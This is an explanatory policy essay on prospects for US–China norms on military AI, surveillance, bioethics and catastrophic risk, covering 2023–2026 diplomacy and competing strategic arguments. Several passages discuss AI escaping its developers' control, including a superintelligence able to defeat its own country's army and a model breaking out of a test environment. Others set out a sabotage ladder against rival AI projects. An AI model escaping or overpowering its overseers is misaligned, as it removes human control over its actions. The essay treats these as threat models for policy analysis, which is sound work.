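# Can the United States and China Agree on Norms for AI? Military Use, Surveillance, Bioethics and Catastrophic Risk

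## Background: what AI norms are and what counts as cooperation

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and since 2023 their governments have talked, on and off, about limits on its use. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents. Two months later, by the US account, they agreed that humans should take part in any military decision that uses AI. None of these understandings is a treaty, and neither government has announced a way to check that the other keeps them.

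Diplomats tend to call such understandings "norms" and the process of reaching them "cooperation". Both words are imprecise, so when two people argue over whether the United States and China can cooperate on AI, one may be thinking of a hotline and the other of inspectors in data centers.

### What a norm is

A norm is a shared expectation about what states may and may not do, whether or not it is written into law. The political scientist Martha Finnemore gives the standard academic definition in *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms* (2017): "a collective expectation for the proper behavior of actors with a given identity". The key word is "collective", because a government cannot create a norm by announcing one. Finnemore's example is hacking foreign companies for their trade secrets. The United States had long condemned it, but a norm against it began to form only when China, Britain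 and other large economies agreed that states should not do it.

That case also shows how much governments' conduct can differ from their stated commitments. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal business secrets by computer to help its own companies. By late 2018 US officials were accusing China of doing it again. If they were right, China was not following a norm it had agreed to. Meanwhile, both governments followed an unwritten rule that spying on each other's governments was acceptable. In 2015 hackers who US officials believed were Chinese copied the records of some 21 million people from the federal personnel agency. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, said publicly that one had to salute them for it and that the United States would have done the same.

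Unwritten norms usually form when behavior is repeated without challenge until everyone expects it. Finnemore reads the 2014 US indictment of five Chinese hackers as partly an attempt to interrupt that process. AI norms could form the same way. If armies let software choose targets for several years and no one objects, a norm permitting it will exist even though nobody negotiated one.

A law binds people and firms inside one country, and courts enforce it. China has binding rules for public chatbots and a compulsory register of algorithms. The US Congress has passed no general law of that kind, and its main AI act, passed in 2020, mostly organizes research and advice.

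The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law. The parties to a treaty are legally bound to keep it. States can also make written commitments that are deliberately non-binding, as they did in the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a declaration on security and human rights in Europe. Non-binding commitments have a practical advantage for American presidents because they do not need a Senate vote.

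A technical standard is narrower still. It is a published method for building, measuring or testing something. In 2023 the US standards agency, NIST, issued a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) calls it the country's most robust approach to governing AI, but adds that it offers limited guidance on managing the risks it helps identify. Some Chinese technical standards are compulsory, including one on labeling AI-generated content. Standards matter to norms because two governments can hardly hold each other to testing models before release unless they agree on what counts as a test.

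Finnemore also distinguishes norms from principles. A principle states a goal but stays vague about who must do what, and governments often prefer principles for that reason. By this measure, "AI should remain under human control" is still a principle. It becomes a norm when the United States and China share an understanding of which person must approve which decision.

### Forms of cooperation

In *After Hegemony*, the political scientist Robert Keohane (1984) wrote that governments cooperate when they "adjust their behavior to the actual or anticipated preferences of others". He distinguished this from harmony, in which each side serves the other's goals simply by pursuing its own. If American and Chinese labs both stopped their chatbots from explaining how to grow anthrax because each government feared terrorists at home, that would be harmony, and it would need no diplomacy. Cooperation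 arises when interests conflict at least partly and someone has to change course, so rivalry alone does not rule it out. Its forms range roughly from weak ones that require little sacrifice to strong ones that require a lot.

The lowest level of cooperation is parallel restraint, in which each side refrains from something in the expectation that the other will too, without signing an agreement. Keohane stresses that this kind of adjustment requires no bargaining. A state gives up only the use of the thing in question and can quickly reverse its decision, but the other side can also reverse its decision, or cheat. Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, but the Soviet Union kept its own program and later expanded it in secret.

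Talks take officials' time, expose them to some political criticism at home, and require each side to reveal a little of what it knows and fears. They can also show each side what the other means by its terms and who makes its decisions. The first official US–China meeting on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024, and Camp and Bachman judge the outcome of that round of diplomacy modest. Scientists and former officials also hold unofficial meetings, known as Track 2, or Track 1.5 when serving officials join. These meetings don't commit any government to anything, so technical detail is easier to discuss.

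A confidence-building measure is a modest step, such as a hotline or advance notice of a test, that lowers the risk of governments misreading each other without limiting their capabilities. One example is the alert channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 as part of the SI Dialogue, the new government talks on AI. "SI" stands for superintelligence, a word researchers use for AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, but which the Trump administration now uses for AI in general. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, also expects the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A government that reports an incident through an alert channel admits a failure and may reveal a weakness, but the channel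 can help in a crisis. If a Chinese AI agent turned up inside an American power company's network, for example, Washington could use the channel to ask whether someone had sent it.

Joint declarations put a government's reputation at stake and give its critics a text to quote. How much they achieve depends on the wording. The two governments described the Shenzhen summit of November 2026 differently. Bessent spoke of an agreement that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The Chinese state news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. The accounts are compatible, but Xi's statement is broader and commits nobody to anything specific.

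The highest level of cooperation is a verified agreement, in which each party can check that the other is complying. The United States and China have none on AI. To get one, each would probably have to let outsiders or monitoring devices near its data centers, chips or models, which it guards for military and commercial reasons. In return, each could risk giving up something that would be dangerous to give up alone. Verification does not depend on whether an agreement is legally binding. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a binding treaty with no inspections, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was a political commitment with extensive inspections.

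### Four domains

The two governments have said the most about AI in war. According to Bessent, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the Shenzhen understanding was that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This leaves open whether a person must approve each strike or only the order that starts the operation.

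The publicly reported agendas of the talks do not include state surveillance, although both governments practice it. Kevin Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, notes that Chinese authorities use face recognition widely and have used AI to enforce policy toward the Uyghur minority in Xinjiang, while US immigration officers are pushing its use as well. A norm on surveillance could settle, for example, whether police may scan every face in a crowd or must first have a suspect. Werbach thinks the two governments might even work together to resist outside limits on such uses. If so, cooperation could lower standards as well as raise them.

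In human genetics, AI models help predict what a change in DNA will do, or which of several embryos is more likely to develop a disease. A Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. Neither the United States nor China allows clinics to start pregnancies with edited embryos. Some American companies already sell rankings of unedited embryos by predicted intelligence, and the two countries have no shared view on whether clinics should be free to use these rankings.

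Catastrophic risk covers AI that escapes its developers' control and AI that helps someone build a biological weapon or bring down critical computer networks. The White House's AI task force has commissioned a report on much the same risks (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Bessent says the alert channel is for national security incidents (The Business Times, *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*), but it is unclear whether the United States would have to alert China if an American model broke out of its test environment and did no damage.

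Military use, surveillance, bioethics and catastrophic risk overlap as subjects because the same AI models, chips and firms are involved in all four. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells the military and intelligence agencies to adopt the most advanced commercial models without delay, and requires agencies to ensure that no supplier can switch off or alter a system on which the forces depend. By the time Trump signed it, the AI company Anthropic had refused to permit the use of its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and the Pentagon had blacklisted the company as a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. The dispute over one company's terms of use was therefore also a dispute about norms for both military use and surveillance.

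The overlap is at least as great in China. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Accelerates State-Led AI Mobilization Under Xi’s ‘New National System’* argues that state direction of the industry has made it increasingly hard to separate civilian from military AI, or public from private. Chips are even more general, since a processor that trains a targeting system can also train a model that reads genomes. US limits on chip exports therefore affect all four domains, whichever one officials had in mind. The overlap also makes limits harder to accept. Werbach points out that many dangerous capabilities of advanced AI, such as finding unknown software flaws, are useful to armies and spies, and neither country is likely to give them up.

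### Who decides, and what they say they want

Authority over AI in Washington is scattered. In October 2026, Trump set up a task force to bring the work together, headed by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Officials in the administration disagree about oversight. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, as encouraging some oversight. David Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael worry that new rules would slow development or reduce competition.

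The Treasury leads the talks with China. The Commerce Department restricts chip exports and runs voluntary reviews of new models, and the Pentagon writes the policy on autonomous weapons. Congress passes laws and controls funding, and two-thirds of the Senate must consent to any treaty. AI companies also decide much themselves. Under a voluntary accord, six of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

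The Communist Party leadership makes the final decisions in China. Gregory Kulacki (2025), in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, describes a very small group at the top that sees AI as one of many tools of government, and below it hundreds of small and medium-sized firms that compete to sell useful products. The roles of the ministries under that group have shifted. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the science ministry coordinated the 2017 national AI plan, while the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, played only a marginal part. Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, now recommends the regulator as the best counterpart for the United States on mandatory testing of advanced models. He suggests the economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, for general AI policy and the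 science ministry for long-term scientific questions. The foreign ministry represents China abroad, and the army answers to a Party commission chaired by Xi.

Bessent's counterpart is He Lifeng, a vice-premier who handles trade. China's commerce ministry describes the September 2026 AI talks as part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two countries therefore discuss AI mainly through economic officials, although some of the hardest questions concern weapons.

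The two governments' stated aims differ more than their conduct does. Trump's memorandum promises "a decisive and enduring AI advantage" over any adversary. It replaced a Biden memorandum that called for a strategy to advance international AI norms, and the public text of Trump's version does not call for one. Xi says the two powers must keep AI "under human control", according to Business Today's report from the September summit. China also wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI and holds that all countries have an equal right to develop it. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, objects that China's program puts state control first and gives little attention to anyone outside government.

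Both positions are more mixed than they sound. Xi has also urged China to take the lead in AI, and his foreign ministry dismissed American executives' calls to slow development for safety's sake as "fear-mongering". Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a more careful US stance in two directives of June 2026, including the same memorandum that promises a decisive advantage. The disagreement over the United Nations looks firmer. The Trump administration rejects global governance of AI, so for now any understanding between the two countries is more likely to come from direct talks than from a body in which every state has a vote.

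## The argument for outpacing China, and the positions against it

*Promethean Rivalry* (2025), Bill Drexel's report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), makes an influential case for a decisive American lead in AI. Drexel thinks the American and Chinese governments need an understanding on war, state surveillance, genetics and catastrophic risk, but he doubts that China will agree to one that matters. He concludes that the United States should get as far ahead as it can. Donald Trump and some of his advisers hold a simpler version of this view. Trump has repeatedly said that the nation that leads in AI "wins". His adviser David Sacks said in September 2026 that the United States could neither trust China to keep a commitment on AI nor check whether it had, according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

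### Drexel's premises

Drexel starts from the Cold War. Nuclear weapons and the moon landing changed how other countries saw the superpowers, he argues, apart from anything they did for military or economic strength. He expects AI to have a similar effect, because it raises questions that concern everyone, such as whether a machine may decide to kill. In steps, his argument runs as follows:

1. The four domains need cooperation between the United States and China.
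2. China will not cooperate in substance.
3. If the two countries have nearly equal capabilities and do not cooperate, a race to the bottom in norms will probably follow.
4. A large American lead would prevent this.
5. The United States should therefore seek decisive technical superiority.

Premise 2 summarizes a separate judgment about each domain. Drexel also rates how much influence the two countries have over what happens there.

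| Domain | US and Chinese influence | Potential for cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| War | Medium | Low |
| State power, including surveillance | High | Negligible |
| Bioethics | High | Low |
| Catastrophic risk | Medium | Medium-low |

Drexel rates influence over war as only medium because less advanced countries can easily adapt AI tools for the battlefield. He sees no incentive to cooperate on state power, and notes that the Chinese government is by far the biggest customer for tools of digital control. He sees great potential for joint work in genetics, as in space exploration, but thinks the two governments' values are too far apart. He gives the best rating to catastrophic risk, which the two governments have also discussed most. Even there, he considers China's poor safety culture a greater danger than the lack of an agreement.

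Seth Center, who led the State Department's delegation to the 2024 Geneva talks, provides the best first-hand support for premise 2. In the WVIA interview *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026), he said that the American side took the task seriously while the Chinese side sought geopolitical advantage. He also thinks China has changed somewhat since then, with more of its researchers taking the risks seriously and its leaders speaking about them a little more openly.

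Drexel still sees a role for diplomacy. He wants the United States to keep promoting norms on military AI and on AI in nuclear command, to write a political declaration on AI in biotechnology, and to continue its diplomacy on AI safety more discreetly. He also proposes that democracies set up a fund equal to 15 percent of China's estimated annual spending on authoritarian technology. But he expects little of this to persuade China, and he wants American officials to talk less about AI's risks, because developing countries suspect that safety rules are meant to hold them back.

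### Does the conclusion follow?

Even if premises 1 to 3 are all true, they give no reason to seek a lead, because norms that erode under parity without cooperation might also erode under a lead without cooperation. Only premise 4, that an American lead would prevent the race to the bottom, could supply that reason.

Premises 1 and 4 are also in tension. If norms in these domains need cooperation, it is hard to see how one country's superiority could supply them. Read charitably, the argument is that cooperation would be best and an American lead second best. A country with the best AI can set an example, sell systems abroad that follow its own rules, and perhaps be more careful. Even on this reading, premise 4 depends on the leader keeping its own standards and the laggard not cutting corners to catch up, and Drexel states neither condition.

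A thought experiment shows why a lead over China and norms both matter. The norm in this example is that no company releases a powerful model before checking whether it would help someone make a biological weapon. The United States could be level with China or far ahead, and in either position it could keep the norm or drop it.

| | The United States keeps the norm | The United States drops the norm |
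|---|---|---|
| **Parity** | American companies test their models. China may do the same, or may gain time by not testing. | Neither country has much reason to test. Drexel fears this outcome. |
| **American lead** | The most capable models get tested. Drexel wants this outcome, but China may still skip tests to catch up. | The most capable models in the world go out untested. |

Gaining a lead moves the United States from the upper row to the lower one, but does not determine which column it is in. The lower right-hand cell may well be the worst of the four, because its untested models are also the most powerful. A lead therefore makes American conduct matter more, and is beneficial only if that conduct is good.

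For a risk like this one, China's conduct matters too, because a pathogen made with a Chinese model would not stay in China. Suppose that at parity each country has a 50 percent chance of keeping the norm, independently of the other. The chance that both keep it is then 25 percent. If an American lead raises the American chance to 70 percent but lowers China's to 20 percent, because China fears falling behind for good, the chance that both keep it drops to 14 percent. If the American chance is 90 percent and China's is 40 percent, it rises to 36 percent. These figures are invented, but anyone who defends premise 4 needs some estimate of how a lead would change each country's chance of keeping the norm.

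#### Would the leader keep its standards?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it by spending the extra time on safety. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that this works only if the leading country regards safety as an important goal, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. The six AI companies' voluntary agreement on outside audits is some evidence against their objection.

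A simpler difficulty is that using a lead for safety work uses it up. Center puts Chinese companies a few months behind American ones. If the United States used those months for extra safety work, China would catch up, and according to premise 3, parity would lead to a race to the bottom. Aschenbrenner's mechanism needs a much longer lead than Center describes.

Drexel partly recognizes the problem. He writes that the United States will have to be "principled" in following its own position on human judgment in war, and he complains that American technology companies often accommodate or even support authoritarian uses of their products abroad. The United States was also ahead when the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic over its terms of use. Its lead did not protect the company that held to the stricter standard, though one dispute does not establish how a leading country behaves.

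#### Would the laggard cut corners?

Brundage and Werner (2025) argue in *America First Meets Safety First* that if Beijing came to see American leadership in AI as a threat to Communist Party rule, it could respond by neglecting safety, bringing forward plans to invade Taiwan, or merging its AI industry behind one national champion. They did not think Beijing saw it that way when they wrote in April 2025. A country far enough behind might also give up racing, and formal models of AI races show that the size of the gap matters a great deal.

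A lead would also do more for some norms than for others. He Jiankui edited embryos in 2018 without any advantage in AI, and the police in Xinjiang can use facial recognition without the world's best model. On catastrophic risk, Drexel suggests that spreading American AI around the world may achieve more than limited agreements with China. But that requires a lead in how many people use American systems, and the United States could have the most capable systems without having the most widely used ones. The Associated Press describes American companies pursuing the most advanced models while China pursues wide adoption of cheaper, open ones.

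### Mutual restraint

Aschenbrenner and others had called for a race to superintelligence before Drexel wrote. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to develop human-level general AI. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) respond to such proposals by accepting their assumptions and working out what follows.

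They grant two assumptions. One is that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, meaning it can overpower any rival, even one with nuclear weapons. The other is that governments are rational, understand what superintelligence would do, and care above all about their own survival.

On these assumptions a race could start a war. China would have reason to attack American data centers, chip factories or networks before the project was finished, since afterwards it would be too late. Secrecy would not help much. If Chinese spies could steal the work, the American lead would disappear, and if they could not, China would have more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman see three ways out for the United States, and none is attractive:

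- China might not have noticed how much superintelligence matters, but then the United States would have no need to race.
- The project might stay hidden, which is unlikely for something that needs enormous data centers.
- China might believe that it could win, but then the race would be so close that nobody had time to spare for safety.

Even if the United States got through all this, it could lose control of what it had built. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general, but they argue that the racers' own assumptions make it more likely and more serious. A country would get decisively ahead only if its AI improved very rapidly, which would leave little time to develop ways to control it. A system that could defeat every other country's army could also defeat the army of the country that made it. If the controls did work, the few people in charge of the system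 would have the same advantage over Congress, the courts and everyone else in the United States.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two governments face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their made-up example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If *p* is the chance that the other side holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better whenever *p* is above one in nine, which is why they think verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

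The result depends heavily on valuing a lone victory at 2. Suppose a government believes that it can win alone, keep control and avoid a war, and so values a lone victory at 11. Racing is then worth 1 + 10*p*, which is always more than the 10*p* from not racing. This turns the trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Much of the disagreement between Aschenbrenner and his critics is about the value of a lone victory, which nobody has a reliable way to estimate.

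Fear that China will build superintelligence can lead the United States to build it, just as confidence can. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If American leaders think a Chinese victory would be as bad as a loss of control, they will build it. Cooperation helps only if it lowers the chance that China will build it.

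For superintelligence, Katzke and Futerman deny premise 2, because restraint would serve China's own interest, and premise 4, because a race for the lead would endanger the country that won it. But they do not object to a general American advantage in technology, and they think arms control for AI as a whole is unlikely to succeed, since AI's military and civilian uses are nearly impossible to tell apart. A reader could accept their argument and still agree with Drexel about surveillance and genetics. Their argument also has a technical weakness, because superintelligence is easy to monitor only as long as it needs very large data centers, and Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to make it possible on widely available hardware in the long run.

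### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Mutual restraint does not require trust. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, share Drexel's distrust of promises. They call a treaty to halt AI development "toothless" without verification, because militaries want the capabilities it would ban. But they think a bid for monopoly would also fail, because China could see a giant American project from space and would not wait for it to succeed.

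What they propose instead is a standoff they call mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Each power lets the other know that it will disable any project that threatens to give one side control of the world or to escape control altogether. The means form a ladder:

- Spies find out what the project is doing.
- Insiders or hackers quietly corrupt its data, its chips or the model itself.
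- Open cyberattacks hit its cooling and power supplies.
- In the last resort, missiles hit the data centers, or the attacker threatens something unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think that protecting a project against all this is close to impossible. Building a data center deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers could still compromise it, and a rival could sabotage it during construction.

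Hendrycks and colleagues think the two governments would have to work to maintain the standoff. The United States and the Soviet Union kept nuclear deterrence stable partly by agreeing in 1972 to limit missile defenses, and they want a similar understanding that neither side will fortify its data centers. They would also have each government say in advance which actions it will respond to and how, and build large data centers far from cities. In time, AI inspectors might check a site and report only whether it complies, without revealing its secrets. The standoff is meant to allow time to develop such verification, and they do not want it to last for decades.

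Drexel considers near-equality without cooperation dangerous. On superintelligence, Hendrycks and colleagues dispute premise 3, arguing that equal vulnerability can restrain both sides. They also reject premise 4, because a rival would sabotage a country that came close to a decisive lead. They still want the United States to compete hard in chips, drones and the economic use of AI.

The main weakness of deterrence is that threats to attack a nuclear power's territory are hard to believe and dangerous to carry out. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) consider deterrence promising but think it would slow AI progress rather than stop it for good. *Against racing to AGI* calls the situation dangerously unstable if developers learn to protect their projects from hacking and other sabotage, because only missile strikes would then be left as a threat. In their later paper with Rendall, they find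 it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war over activity that looks harmless, unless the other side's AI was plainly improving itself at great speed.

Timing is also a problem, because the most dangerous stage of an AI project could look like ordinary work from outside, while a missile launch is visible at once. In any case, the threat can cover only the most extreme projects, since neither government is going to bomb a data center over face recognition or embryo ranking.

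### Competition with cooperation on selected risks

Brundage and Werner take a more modest position. They want the United States to compete vigorously but work with China where the two countries' interests overlap, on guardrails against catastrophic harm. They compare this to the Cold War, when the superpowers competed in both weapons and reactor sales but also signed arms control agreements and set up hotlines.

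Their argument bears on whether the United States can get a decisive lead at all, which Drexel's premises leave out. Export controls have slowed China's progress, they write, but have also pushed its researchers to do more with fewer chips. Each tenfold increase in computing power brings much less than a tenfold improvement, so a country with less computing power can stay fairly close. They therefore think China will have very powerful AI sooner or later, even if American AI remains better. If they are right, the United States will have to live with near parity whether or not it cooperates.

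By 2026 several American analysts had proposed narrower forms of cooperation. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose that officials and engineers exchange technical methods for dealing with cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems, without negotiating anything. Export controls, policy on open models and Chinese access to American models would be off the agenda. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) likewise opposes any deal that trades advanced chips for Chinese promises on safety. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that some former officials support the talks for competitive reasons, because they expect Washington to learn about China's advances and weaknesses. Chinese officials presumably realize this and may say less as a result.

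Semafor reported in May 2026 that the argument over such talks does not follow party lines in Washington. The disagreement is also smaller than it may seem. Even Drexel sees some potential for cooperation on catastrophic risk, which he rates as medium-low. Those who favor selective cooperation deny premise 2 mainly for catastrophic risk. They can point to the formal dialogue and the incident channel that the two governments were developing in November 2026, according to Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026). Most of them say much less about surveillance or genetics.

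This is also the position's main weakness. It works best where interests already overlap, and it may not address the hardest norms. Even on catastrophic risk, it is hard to separate safety from capability, because an engineer who explains how to test a model for hacking skills also reveals something about hacking. Brundage and Werner admit that the two are deeply intertwined. They also want Washington to reassure Beijing that it does not mean to destabilize the Party's authority. That may be good advice for avoiding a disaster, but it is awkward for anyone who, like Drexel, wants the United States to lead an ideological contest over how states use AI on their own people.

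### The Chinese scholars' case

In an essay in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing blames poor cooperation on "excessive securitisation", the habit of treating a technology mainly as a security threat. If American officials interpret every Chinese advance as a loss for the United States, she argues, working with China on safety becomes politically difficult just when it is most needed. Each side may also mistake the other's technical failures for attacks. On this account, premise 2 is partly self-fulfilling, because the United States expects China not to cooperate and acts in ways that make cooperation less likely.

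Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, suggests that the two countries see themselves as "co-risk bearers". He sees room for joint work on assessing the risks of advanced models, on biosecurity and on terrorists' use of AI. He is much more cautious about military AI, where he would build on the 2024 understanding about nuclear weapons rather than rush into substantive talks. His view of military cooperation is therefore fairly close to Drexel's rating of low, but his reasons are distrust and the difficulty of verification rather than Chinese unwillingness.

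The Tsinghua authors have some support outside China. Rendall and colleagues think it far from clear that China is racing to superintelligence, and they cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of such a race comes almost entirely from American-linked sources. They add that China might start racing if the story became widely believed. Chinese officials have meanwhile used friendlier language. Before the May 2026 summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, called for a "race to the top" on safety, according to the newsletter aisafetychina.

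Xiao asks for a change of mindset in Washington but not in Beijing. Yet Xi has told China to take the lead in AI, and in Center's account of Geneva, Chinese diplomats treated a meeting about safety as a contest for advantage. American suspicion can explain some of that behavior, since US export controls were already in place. It can explain all of it only if Chinese officials would have discussed the technical risks seriously with a less suspicious partner. The SI Dialogue offers a partial test of this, because Bessent expects it to include an exchange of testing methods.

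## Diplomatic intransigence: what it means and whether the record shows it

Drexel's second premise is that China will not cooperate in substance, which amounts to accusing it of diplomatic intransigence. A government is intransigent if it persistently refuses to make or accept terms that would serve its own interest. By this definition, China could reject an agreement that kept its AI industry in second place without being intransigent, just as the United States is not intransigent when it refuses to sell China its best chips.

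It is safer to judge intransigence by what each government says it wants than by what serves its interests. Another government's interests are hard to judge, and American analysts may too easily assume that those interests match American proposals. Xi says AI must stay under human control, and Bessent says he wants to prevent misunderstandings between the two countries' systems. If either government kept rejecting easy and safe steps toward its own stated aim, that would be evidence of intransigence.

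### Other reasons for saying no

Suppose American officials propose that each government warn the other within 24 hours when one of its companies loses control of an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on its own. China refuses. We would expect it to act differently depending on its reason for refusing. It might be bargaining hard and willing to accept a three-day deadline. It might distrust the United States and fear that American spies would use the warnings to find weak points in Chinese networks. It might lack the capacity to comply because no Chinese office learns of such accidents within a day. Or it might be linking the proposal to another issue, and refusing in order to obtain chips or a reduction in American arms sales to Taiwan.

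| Explanation | Conduct to expect | What would end the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Hard bargaining | Counteroffers and late concessions | Better terms on the same issue |
| Distrust | Demands for reciprocity or proof, but willingness to take small, reversible steps | Verification, or a record of kept promises |
| Lack of capacity | Agreement in principle, then missed dates and delegates who cannot answer questions | Staff, reporting rules and technical knowledge |
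| Linkage | Talks that stop and restart with events elsewhere | A concession on the other issue |
| Intransigence | No counteroffer, or new objections once the other side has met the old ones | Nothing the other side could reasonably offer |

A government can have several of these motives at once, and one that only wants to delay can pretend to be distrustful. Linkage is the hardest to classify. A government that suspends safety talks over Taiwan gives up something useful in the hope of gaining something it values more. This is bargaining across two issues if the hope is realistic, but it differs little from intransigence if the government does it for years and gains nothing.

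A single refusal is weak evidence of intransigence. How a government responds when the terms change is more informative. Outsiders know only the offers that officials have disclosed, so any judgment of either government is provisional.

### From San Francisco to Busan, 2023–2025

Biden and Xi met near San Francisco in November 2023, two weeks after both governments had signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in Britain. China had broken off most military talks in August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Xi agreed to restore them, and the two presidents agreed that their governments should talk about AI. Lau reports in *China, US see the risks AI systems can bring* that they gave no specifics. Guangyu Qiao-Franco, who studies politics and AI at Radboud University, told Lau that the two countries might not get beyond the non-binding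 guidelines on autonomous weapons that both had accepted in 2019. Qiao-Franco thought the United States had an incentive to limit China's technology and China had one to escape those limits.

The Geneva talks followed in May 2024. According to the Institute for China-America Studies in Washington (ICAS, 2024), American officials raised China's "misuse" of AI and wanted to discuss safety, while the Chinese side wanted AI "for good" and a larger role for the United Nations. Chinese officials also objected to American restrictions on their technology industry. Neither government announced an agreement or a date for a second round.

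Some of the difficulty may have come from differing definitions. ICAS quotes Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, on an unofficial dialogue in Thailand. He said the Americans took a while to understand that the Chinese defined lethal autonomous weapons differently. A side that refuses to restrict something can look more stubborn than it is if the other side defines that thing more broadly.

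China cooperated with the United States on some issues in 2024, even though relations were bad. In July it suspended government talks on arms control and nonproliferation, blaming American arms sales to Taiwan. But that same year it co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI at the UN General Assembly, and the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. Biden and Xi also reached their understanding on nuclear weapons that November.

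The United States and China held no second round of official AI talks for more than two years after Geneva. The change of US administration explains part of that gap. Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The next month, the United States declined to sign the declaration of an international AI summit in Paris, which China signed.

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, for the first time in six years. Earlier that month, China had imposed wide controls on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers worldwide depend on. The United States had just extended its technology controls to the subsidiaries of restricted Chinese companies. Each side agreed to suspend its measure for a year, according to Euro2day's *Εμπορική εκεχειρία ενός έτους συμφώνησαν Τραμπ-Σι*. The two leaders discussed chips, though not the most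 advanced ones, and announced nothing on AI risk. The deal closely fits hard bargaining. Both governments adopted costly measures and traded them away within weeks, which shows that they could reach a deal when each had something the other wanted.

### The Beijing and Washington summits of 2026

Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026. A few days later, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had had "constructive exchanges" on AI, and China confirmed that the governments would hold a formal dialogue (South China Morning Post, 2026). The White House promised "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit. According to Liu (2026) of the Council on Foreign Relations, American officials used this phrase for a set of business deals, while Chinese officials used it for a doctrine of how the two powers should get along. Liu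 calls the result a "mutually useful ambiguity".

By July the two governments were planning to discuss AI during Xi's return visit. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said that the Trump administration wanted the talks because it feared losing its lead, and that it would tighten its controls on Chinese AI anyway. If Chinese officials believed this, distrust alone would have given them a reason to refuse.

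Neither the United States nor China refused to set up an AI safety channel. On September 20, at trade talks in New York, Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. He kept export controls on chips out of the proposal, and by the next day China had not said publicly whether it accepted, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Within a week both governments had announced the channel, according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026). They also agreed to speed up work on communication between their militaries in a crisis.

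At the same summit in Washington, Trump and Xi set up the SI Dialogue. The White House said the dialogue was for exchanging views on the "risks and benefits" of the technology and promised another meeting by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese government called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*).

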